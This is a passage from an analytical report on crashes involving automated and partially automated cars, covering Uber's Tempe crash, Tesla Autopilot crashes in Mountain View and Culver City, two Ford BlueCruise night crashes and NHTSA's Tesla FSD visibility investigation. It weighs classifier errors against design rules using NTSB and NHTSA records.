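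*Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* cites a test by Intel in which Mobileye's system detected Herzberg in the poor video one second before the impact. That is late, but it shows that at least one model could detect her in the dark before the collision.

Uber's car also had eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, both of which work in the dark. Uber allowed testing at any time of day or night, so a dark road was within the system's operational design domain.

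### What the car recorded

Uber gave investigators the driving system's data and a playback of its sensor output from the Tempe crash, whereas the camera images from the Williston crash were missing. Uber's system had reported no faults. The NTSB's final report and its *Vehicle Automation Report* both include a timeline that the NTSB built from Uber's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Sensor | Class assigned | Predicted path |
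|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar | Other (unknown object) | Static; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Lidar | Vehicle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Lidar | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Lidar | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left through lane |
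| 2.6 | 44.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Static; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Lidar | Bicycle | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Lidar | Other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Lidar | Bicycle | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

After classifying an object, the software predicted its path from a goal typical of its class and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the software had detected it before. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object in the class "other", which it treated as standing still and ignored unless the object was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its history and predicted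 its path as if it had just appeared.

At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 350 feet ahead and had walked 10 feet from the median. The radar detected her and estimated her speed, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the software classified her as an unknown object. It had no history for this object and could not calculate a velocity, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. At 4.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her as a vehicle, which restarted her history, and it again predicted that she would not move.

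The class then stayed the same long enough for the software to use some history, and at 3.9 seconds it predicted that this "vehicle" would travel up the left through lane, parallel to the car. Herzberg had just entered that lane, but she was walking across it. For the next second or so, her class switched back and forth between vehicle and other. With each switch, the software lost her history and predicted that she would stand still. When the class held, it again predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car, so neither triggered braking.

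At 2.6 seconds the class became bicycle. This was closer to the truth, since she was pushing one, but it led to the same two predictions, first static and then along the left lane. At 1.5 seconds she was an unknown object again, and by now she was partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer around her on the right. That plan could work only if she stood still, because she was walking to the right herself. By 1.2 seconds the class was bicycle again, the predicted path lay fully in the car's lane, and there was no longer room to steer around her. (The car had lost a little speed by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.)

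Based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report, the pedestrian was about 20 feet from the median when she entered the left through lane, 3.9 seconds before impact. She had covered the last 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second. Continuing in a straight line at that speed would put her about 43 feet from the median at impact, in the right-hand through lane, where the car hit her. This reconstruction is rough, but it doesn't require knowing whether the object was a person, a bicycle or a car. When she entered the left through lane, the car was still 243 feet away and could have stopped in about 140 feet, even under Uber's own limits on braking.

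### The classifier's errors

The changing classifications are the part of the failure most likely to have a learned cause. The NTSB doesn't describe how the classifier worked, but it mentions that systems of this kind rely on machine learning. Engineers certainly wrote some of the rules for combining radar, lidar and camera data. It is therefore only an inference, though a reasonable one, that a trained model produced the wrong classifications.

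Uber later provided evidence that the sensor data had been good enough to recognise Herzberg in time. At the NTSB's request, it assessed how a September 2018 version of its software would have handled the same situation. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. According to Uber, the software also predicted that she would cross in front of the car, and it would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

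At 4.5 seconds she was not yet visible in the forward camera's recording, so the new software must have relied on lidar and radar, or on camera data that the recording doesn't show. If the result is right, the information needed to recognise her was available in time.

This result calls for caution, partly because it comes from Uber, whose engineers had known for months what the object was and could have adjusted the software to suit this crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* also describes the exercise as a simulation of "the sensor data from the crash", which would be a proper test of a different model on the same data, but its final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and Herzberg's known positions. A reconstructed scene might be easier for the software to interpret than the original recording.

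The NTSB is inconsistent about why the original software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage, it attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider jaywalking pedestrians. That sounds like an engineer's rule rather than a learned error. Elsewhere, it says the system could identify pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. The system might still have predicted a crossing from the observed movement of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

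The second explanation is more convincing. It treats choosing a class and choosing a goal as separate steps, as the NTSB does in its description of the software. A rule about crosswalks might also have ruled out the right class, but it can't explain why the software kept switching between three wrong ones (vehicle, bicycle and other).

The software had a class for pedestrians, which it failed to assign, and it lacked a rule that pedestrians might cross anywhere. Popular summaries tend to merge these two failures. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* does so in its headline, and *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) includes an account in which the car "had not been programmed to classify a jaywalker", though the software did not need a separate class for jaywalkers.

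### The rules for predicting a path

Leaving out a rule for jaywalking pedestrians was a design choice that is hard to defend. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians. Uber also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators for these encounters. The company evidently knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, but it left the operators to deal with them.

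The loss of tracking history probably did more harm. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), an analysis of responsibility for the crash, attributes the failure to predict Herzberg's path to the loss of this information each time her classification changed. A classifier often changes its label for a distant or unusual object, but the object's earlier positions remain correct whatever its class. The NTSB gives no reason for discarding the history. One possibility is that a change of class can mean the tracker has confused two objects, which would make the old positions misleading. Even so, when the positions form a steady series along one line, there is good reason to keep them.

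Treating unknown objects as static made matters worse. An object the software could not identify might well start to move, or be moving already, so assuming it would stay still was the least cautious prediction.

After the crash, Uber changed the first two of these rules. The revised software could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions even if it reclassified the object.

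### The last 1.2 seconds

By the time the software predicted a collision, other rules limited its response. Uber defined an emergency as a situation needing deceleration above 7 metres per second squared, or jerk (the rate at which deceleration changes) above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second. This delay, which Uber called action suppression, gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

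If the danger remained after one second, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and began slowing the car gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to reduce the force of an impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

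Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. Tesla had the same worry about false alarms from overhead signs. A pause is easier to justify if someone is watching the road, and Uber's rules assumed that the operator was doing so.

The limit on jerk mattered at least as much as the pause, which gets much of the attention. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had started braking immediately, but within the jerk limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These rough calculations, which ignore any delay in the brakes, suggest that removing the pause alone would have achieved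 little and that the best chance of avoiding her was in the seconds before the pause.

Accounts of the crash often simplify the facts about emergency braking. The 2026 survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, for example, lists disabled emergency braking among the failures. The NTSB's preliminary report had quoted Uber as saying that emergency braking was disabled, but the final report shows that Uber had completely switched off only Volvo's system. Uber's own system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared when that would avoid a collision.

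### Would Volvo's own system have stopped?

The XC90 came from the factory with City Safety, which included a collision warning and AEB for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. City Safety switched off automatically whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

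Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking would have started 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it can't show that Volvo's camera would have detected the pedestrian at night. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, went further than this evidence allows when he wrote in a separate statement that the Volvo system was "better able to detect a pedestrian" that night. The simulated system detected her at 50 metres, but she appears in the recording from Uber's forward camera at roughly 38. If Volvo's camera had detected her only at that distance, the warning would have come late, but the AEB might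 still have braked on time. It would have had about 0.6 seconds to recognise her before it had to act, 1.4 seconds before impact.

Physical tests give some further support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a 2017 XC90 and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology could avoid an adult pedestrian at up to 37 mph, slower than the Uber car was going.

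When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it left Volvo's warning and AEB on. It had moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command would take priority. It had also removed the one-second pause and now allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is little evidence of how the changes would have worked at 45 mph.

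### The probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was visually distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a system that rarely fails. It attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

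The car's inward-facing camera showed that Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and raised her eyes about one second before it. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reported that Tempe police also concluded the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road.

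A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, deny in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that she was watching the show, and they put most of the blame on Uber. They also describe this part of Mill Avenue as "darkened", which is hard to reconcile with the lighting study. The NTSB's findings give more support to their complaint about Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown operators using their phones.

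The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. But it treated this as a failure of safety management and did not determine how much of the software's error came from the classifier and how much from the rules around it.

### Detection without recognition

Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, so it is wrong to say that the system did not see her. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a commentary on the preliminary findings, is more accurate in saying that perception failed even though radar and lidar had detected her from over 100 metres away. Perception includes identifying an object, and Uber's software never correctly identified her.

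The record therefore gives little evidence that the system as a whole failed for optical reasons. Lidar and radar measured the pedestrian's position well before she appears in the camera's recording, and those positions were enough to predict her path even without the correct classification. Darkness may still have been a trigger, since the classification drew on the camera as well as lidar and radar, and a clear daylight image might have made it more stable. Nobody has published a test of this.

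The evidence best supports a learned cause and a design cause together. The classifier failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, and the path rules then discarded evidence that could have compensated. Correct and consistent classification might have saved the pedestrian even under the old rules. It is less certain that better rules might have saved her with the old classifier, because the software repeatedly predicted that she would travel along the lane even when it had a fraction of a second of history to use.

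The system's design was a more important cause than the classifier's errors. The NTSB documented the design rules directly, whereas the case against the classifier depends partly on Uber's simulation. Engineers also had good reason to expect classification errors in a system still under development. The NTSB called identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system, and said that developers should anticipate such limitations and add further layers of safety. Uber's path rules worked only if the classifier was consistent, and its emergency rules relied on the operator to be watching the road.

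## Investigated crashes involving lane markings and stopped vehicles

The NTSB investigated all four crashes described here, in which customers' partially automated cars hit a highway barrier, a stationary fire truck, or cars stopped in a traffic lane. Elaine Herzberg, by contrast, was walking when Uber's test car hit her. Two of the four crashes happened in the morning and two at night, so comparing them gives some indication of how much the light mattered.

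### Mountain View: steering by the wrong line

At 9:27 a.m. on 23 March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autopilot on. The far-left of the six southbound lanes there is an exit lane for State Route 85, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The Tesla was in the lane beside it, which continues along US-101. Where the two lanes split, a paved wedge called a gore opens between them and leads to a concrete barrier. The car moved left into the gore and hit the end of the barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, an Apple engineer named Walter Huang.

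A lane-keeping system estimates the positions of its lane's two edges and steers between them. At a gore, the left edge of one lane and the right edge of the other start at the same point and spread apart, so the camera detects two lines that could be the same edge. In Mountain View, the paint on the left edge of the Tesla's lane was worn. The NTSB concluded that the vision system had probably stopped tracking that line and followed the clearer one on the far side of the gore.

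Simple geometry shows how this could pull a car off course. Suppose the true lane is 12 feet wide and the software mistakes the gore's far line for the lane's left edge. When the gore is 6 feet wide, the apparent lane is 18 feet wide and its middle is 3 feet too far left. When the gore is 12 feet wide, the middle is 6 feet too far left, and a car following it straddles the worn line. At that point the gore is as wide as a lane and has a white line on each side.

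The timeline in NTSB's *HWY18FH011 Preliminary* (2018) fits this account. The car began to steer left seven seconds before the impact, while it was following another vehicle at about 65 mph. Four seconds before the impact, it was no longer following a vehicle, and in the last three seconds it sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph because Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph. He had been using Autopilot for nearly 19 minutes, according to *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* (2018) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers.

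Autosteer gave no alert, presumably because it still had two lines to steer by. The car failed to brake for a different reason. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed its collision warning and AEB to detect a crash attenuator, the energy-absorbing cushion at the end of such a barrier. Four seconds before the impact, the car was nearly 400 feet from the barrier, about twice the distance it needed to stop. An earlier crash had already crushed the attenuator, which the NTSB described as nonoperational. This made the impact worse, but a system not designed to detect an intact attenuator was no more likely to brake for a crushed one. The NTSB later asked NHTSA to expand its testing of collision avoidance systems, and NHTSA (2020) replied in a letter that June.

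The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Report Says Tesla Was Accelerating at Time of Fatal Mountain View* (2018) mentions a clear day. At the time of the crash, the sun was about 26 degrees above the horizon, a little south of east. Southbound US-101 runs south-east through Mountain View, so the sun was ahead of the car and somewhat to its left. The sun's position is calculated from the date and the map, and the NTSB's probable cause doesn't mention glare. The sun was probably too high to appear in the part of the image that showed the road, but it could have added flare or made pale, worn paint harder to tell from pale concrete.

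Even so, the steering error is unlikely to have had an optical cause. If the car followed the far line of the gore, the camera must have recorded that line well. The images also contained other clues to the true lane, including the vehicle ahead, which stayed on the highway, and eventually the barrier. Before the crash, Huang had complained that Autopilot steered towards this barrier. A repeated error at one place suggests a fixed cause, such as the paint, although on a regular morning commute the sun would also be in much the same position each time.

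The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Autopilot steering the car into the gore "due to system limitations", together with Huang's lack of response. It attributed his lack of response to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction, probably by a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers. In a separate finding, it attributed the limitations to the software that processed the camera's images. This is the closest the NTSB has come to describing a learned cause, though it doesn't use the term or distinguish trained models from rules written by engineers. The inference here is that worn paint triggered a steering error with a learned cause, and that the lack of braking had a design cause.

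### Culver City: a fire truck behind another vehicle

Two months earlier, at about 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a 2014 Tesla Model S was in the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. According to NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*, a fire truck stood diagonally across that lane because its crew was attending to a crash on the other side of the freeway. A police vehicle was parked behind the truck on the left shoulder. Both had their emergency lights on, according to an NTSB factual report (2019).

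The Tesla was behind a large SUV or pickup, which changed lanes shortly before reaching the truck. The Tesla then sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph, according to NTSB records reported by Fortune (2019). Nobody was hurt. Autopilot had been on for the last 13 minutes 48 seconds, and the driver's hands were off the wheel for all but 51 seconds of that time, according to FenderBender (2019).

The acceleration was normal behaviour for a cruise control. The driver had set a speed of 80 mph, and the system was holding the car at about 21 mph only because of the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle moved out of the lane, three to four seconds before the impact, the system accelerated towards the set speed and did not slow for the fire truck. The collision warning sounded about half a second before the impact, and the AEB never engaged.

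The late view of the truck does not seem to explain the crash, because the car had enough room to stop. Based on its speeds, the car was roughly 110 to 150 feet from the truck when the lane ahead cleared. At 21 mph, it could have stopped in about 21 feet, so most of the gap would have remained even after half a second of processing. At highway speed, the same three or four seconds would have left far less room for error.

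The sun was again in front of the car. It was about 17 degrees above the horizon in the south-east, and I-405 runs roughly south-east through Culver City. If the sky was clear, the camera faced a fairly low sun and the side of the truck facing the car was in shade. Glare is therefore a possible trigger, and nobody outside Tesla can rule out an optical cause for the camera's part in the failure without seeing its frames. But glare doesn't affect radar, and a fire truck is a very large metal object. If the radar received an echo, something in the software kept the car from acting on it.

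This car used the same generation of equipment as the one at Williston, so it probably needed both sensors to agree before braking for an unclassified object. The truck was also parked diagonally, which made it a poor match for a camera chip trained on the rear ends of vehicles. The most likely cause is the system's design, possibly combined with a learned cause, but the evidence is weaker than for Williston because nobody has published a track test of this situation with this car.

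In its probable cause statement, reproduced on the owners' forum Tesla Motors Club, the NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance, an Autopilot design that let him disengage from driving, and his use of Autopilot in ways that conflicted with Tesla's guidance. NHTSA later examined a wider group of Tesla crashes at emergency scenes.

### Why software discards stationary echoes

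A stopped vehicle poses the same problem for radar as the crossing trailer at Williston. When a car traveling at 70 mph approaches a truck moving ahead of it at 60 mph, the closing speed is 10 mph, which distinguishes the truck from objects fixed to the ground. A stopped truck has a closing speed of 70 mph, the same as every bridge, sign, guardrail and metal plate ahead.

Height could distinguish a truck from a sign above the road, but many car radars measure vertical angles poorly or not at all. A sign 15 feet above the radar is less than 2 degrees above straight ahead at a distance of 500 feet. At 100 feet the angle is more than 8 degrees, which is much easier to measure, but a car at highway speed is by then far too close to stop. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 29 feet from 25 mph and about 243 feet from 72 mph. The faster car therefore has to start braking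 about eight times farther away, where the radar is least able to distinguish a vehicle from a structure.

Stopped vehicles are also rare compared with the things that resemble them. If a car passes 1,000 signs and bridges for every vehicle stopped in its lane, and its software mistakes 1 percent of those structures for a vehicle, it would brake for ten structures for every real obstacle. Even a low rate of false stops adds up over large distances. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers reached 1 billion miles with Ford's hands-free system in the autumn of 2026. At one false stop per 100,000 miles, they would have had 10,000 false stops.

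Engineers have often programmed radar software to ignore echoes from objects that have not moved since the radar first detected them. If a car brakes to a halt in front of the radar, the software can keep it as a target because it has already tracked the car moving. It has no record of movement for a car that stopped before the radar detected it. If another vehicle hides the stopped car until the last moment, as in Culver City, the software also has less time to gather other evidence.

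A camera can supply that evidence, but the software has to estimate speed from how quickly the object grows in the image, and at long range the object hardly grows.

### Two Fords at night

Ford's BlueCruise is a partial automation system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera checks that they are facing the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, published on 31 March 2026, covers two crashes of 2022 Mustang Mach-Es that happened eight days apart.

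At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Ford hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help the driver of a disabled Toyota Prius, and both men died. Neither Ford braked or swerved before the impact.

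Several functions could have slowed these cars, and they followed different rules. The adaptive cruise control, which BlueCruise uses to manage speed, was designed not to respond above 65 mph to any vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Ford told the NTSB that this limit was meant to avoid dangerous braking for signs, overpasses and bridge supports. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph, but both cars were traveling above 70 mph, so the limit applied either way. Ford did not mention it in the owner's manual.

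The AEB had no such cut-off for vehicles and, according to the manual, could detect them at any speed the car could reach. But it needed the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale of 0 to 5, from the combined camera and radar data. Ford representatives told the NTSB that they did not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

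### Was it too dark?

The San Antonio crash happened on a road with lamps about every 270 feet along the centre barrier. The weather was clear, and the road was straight for 1,300 feet before the Honda, which gave the Ford's driver about 12 seconds to see it. When the police arrived, the Honda's tail lights were lit and its hazard light was flashing. Investigators also found a stretched filament in one of its rear bulbs. A filament stretches like this when it is jolted while hot, so a brake or parking light was on at impact.

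The driver told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all." He had looked at the road for about one of the last five seconds, so his description is weak evidence of what a camera could have recorded. A woman driving ahead of him did not remember any lights on the Honda either, but she saw it in time to change lanes.

The Ford's BlueCruise module should have stored camera images and sensor readings from the San Antonio crash, but it recorded nothing, possibly because the impact cut its power. It is therefore impossible to check whether the hazard appeared in the sensor data. Data from other modules show that automatic emergency braking was switched on but that the system never requested it.

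The Philadelphia crash site was darker. It lay between two street lamps, one 170 feet before the point of impact and the other 114 feet past it, and police photographs show little direct light there. The road curved over a slight crest, which limited the driver's line of sight to the Elantra to 524 feet, or about five seconds of travel. Another car, a Hyundai Genesis, had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have blocked part of that view.

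Here the module did record the crash. The table combines its sensor log with the three images it saved before and at the impact.

| Seconds before impact | Forward camera image | Vehicle ahead, from camera and radar combined | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Distant lights or reflectors | Moving, 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right | None |
| 1.8 | No image saved | Moving, 233 feet ahead and 16 feet to the right | None |
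| 1.6 to 0.6 | At 1.0: a car about 100 feet away, apparently with a person beside it | None | None |
| 0.4 | No image saved | Stationary, 49 feet ahead, confidence 0 | None |
| 0.2 | No image saved | Stationary, 26 feet ahead, confidence 0 | None |
| 0 | The same car, just before impact | Stationary, confidence 0 | Requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis leaving the Ford's path. For the next second the system reported no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was less than 170 feet away and getting closer. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds came only from the radar, because the camera never reported a threat. It adds that a radar signal alone may not have been enough for the software to trigger emergency braking.

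The image from one second before the impact is the best evidence on whether the failure was optical. The module saved it at only 120 by 160 pixels, yet investigators could still make out the car and the shape of a person. The camera should have delivered at least as much detail to the software, so an optical cause cannot explain why the system still reported nothing at that moment. The camera's blockage checks were also normal. Either a trained model missed the Elantra or some rule rejected it, and the log doesn't show which.

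One second before impact was too late to stop, however. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from 100 feet would have cut the speed at impact from 72 mph to about 55. To stop completely, the car had to start braking about 240 feet away, before the module saved its first image. That image, taken from 209 feet, shows only lights or reflectors in the distance. It or the full-resolution original might have contained the Elantra's rear lights, but nobody can tell from the published record. It is therefore undetermined whether the camera had enough information in time to *prevent* the crash.

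### What the agencies blame

The NTSB mainly blamed the drivers. In San Antonio, it found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, probably by the navigation screen, resulting from overreliance on BlueCruise. In Philadelphia, it cited the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

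The board listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. For the Philadelphia crash, it instead listed the driver's speed, about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting function properly with BlueCruise.

In its only finding that mentions darkness, the NTSB concluded that the combination of a stationary vehicle, highway speed and night was likely beyond the Ford's collision warning and AEB. It did not test how much each factor contributed. In American safety-rating tests at the time, cars with AEB approached a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, while European tests went up to about 50 mph. The board describes the filter in the cruise control at some length, but does not mention it in its findings or probable causes and does not recommend that Ford remove it.

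NHTSA came closer to mentioning the filter. It opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and moved to an engineering analysis in January 2025, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By then it had recorded 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving these and similar Ford vehicles. Many drivers complained that they had to brake hard because the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow-moving vehicle. NHTSA wrote that limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speeds and at night "appear to be factors", and separately mentioned poor performance in insufficient light.

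In June 2025, NHTSA sent Ford a further request for information (NHTSA, 2025). Ford replied on 6 August and later amended some of its answers. NHTSA's 18-month target for an engineering analysis passed in July 2026, and as of early December there is no public sign of a recall or a closing report. The agency has also opened a similar case about openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

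### A design cause in the dark

If the Fords had approached the same stopped cars at noon, at the same speed, the cruise control would still not have slowed down because of the rule, which applied even to vehicles that the sensors had detected. A better camera or a better-trained model would have made no difference while the rule stayed in place. This part of the failure therefore had a design cause in both crashes, though that is an inference from Ford's description of the system, and neither agency states it in those terms.

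Ford's rule was a reasonable response to a sensor limitation, since a distant radar echo may not contain enough information to tell a car from a bridge. But above the speed threshold, the rule applied to every stationary vehicle, however good the evidence for it was. A stationary car with its lights on, on a straight and lit road, was treated the same as a faint echo at the limit of the radar's range. Engineers could have made BlueCruise slow gently when the evidence was moderate, or kept it below the speed at which it stopped responding to stationary vehicles.

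The objection is stronger for the AEB, where the software did evaluate the evidence. Requiring a confidence of 5 was a design choice, but the low confidence could have come from a dark image, a weak model, or both. Darkness may well have been a trigger there, and the cause of the San Antonio crash remains undetermined. Driving the same car toward a stopped vehicle at the same speed by day and by night would show how much the light mattered. NHTSA planned vehicle tests for its engineering analysis but has not published any results.

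Under a federal standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029, automatic emergency braking (AEB) must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night with low-beam headlights. Between 62 and about 90 mph, AEB must still activate, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction. The NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph that began hard braking 146 feet from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph.

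## Defect investigations of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and at emergency scenes

Darkness may have been a trigger in the two Ford crashes, but NHTSA has not published a test of this. Its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) focused on visibility from the start. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after Tesla had reported four crashes in which a car using FSD drove into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD relies on cameras alone. It does more than Autopilot, since it also handles city streets and junctions, but it is still partial automation and the driver must watch the road.

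The evaluation took 17 months, about twice the agency's target. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and raised the estimated number of cars from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754. By then it was counting nine crashes, with one death and one injury. (A separate investigation concerns traffic violations by cars using FSD, red-light running among them, and KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* puts the number of reports at more than 50.)

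### The death near Rimrock

The fatal crash happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. According to the state's Department of Public Safety, quoted in an Associated Press report on KQED, two vehicles collided just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023 and blocked the left lane. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people from it were on the road directing traffic when a 2021 Tesla Model Y hit the 4Runner and one of them, 71-year-old Johna Story. NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, possibly because 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in Universal Time.

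Sunset there was at about 5:17 p.m. that day, so the sun was less than three degrees above the horizon, in the west-southwest, at the time of the crash. The first two vehicles had crashed because of the glare, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

In June 2025, Bloomberg published footage from the Tesla, which Axios cited as an example of how sun or dust can blind FSD. In the video, as Carscoops describes it, direct sunlight makes the road ahead impossible to see, but a car in the right lane slows down, other vehicles are stopped on the right shoulder, and a bystander waves for traffic to slow. The Tesla veers left, then back towards the road, and hits the 4Runner and Story. The Tesla's driver told police that by the time he saw the stopped cars, "I had no place to go to avoid them."

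The white road in the clip is only weak evidence of what the camera sent to the software, but a bystander visible in the clip must also have been in the original footage. The camera therefore recorded signs of trouble ahead, even if it didn't record the 4Runner until too late.

According to Carscoops, the police report doesn't mention FSD or Autopilot, but NHTSA lists the death among the crashes that Tesla reported as involving FSD. The public record doesn't show when FSD switched off, or whether the driver or the software steered left at the end. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case settled in 2026 on undisclosed terms, so that evidence won't come out at a trial.

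On this record, glare almost certainly triggered the crash. Why the system failed to detect the 4Runner is undetermined, because nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check whether the white part of the image contained any trace of it. An optical cause is a poor explanation for the failure to slow down, because the other car's braking, the waving bystander and the glare itself were all visible in the image, and each was a reason to slow down.

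### What NHTSA alleges

NHTSA first described the problem broadly, as a failure of FSD's engineering controls to react appropriately to reduced visibility. In March 2026 it narrowed this description in two documents with the same title as the original document. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closes the preliminary evaluation, and the other opens the engineering analysis. Both allege that, in reduced visibility, FSD's degradation detection system fails "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

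Degradation detection is software that should identify when the camera images are no longer clear enough. Under the new wording, a Tesla that hits a van in fog is defective if this software did not detect the poor visibility, or detected it but did not warn the driver properly. Failing to detect the van does not by itself make the car defective.

NHTSA found that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions impairing the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA then learned from Tesla's responses of additional crashes in similar surroundings, where the system also missed the impairment or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA doesn't say how many additional crashes there were, but its table lists the manufacturer as the source for two of the nine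 crashes, which may be the ones it means. It also lists six more recent incidents as potentially related.

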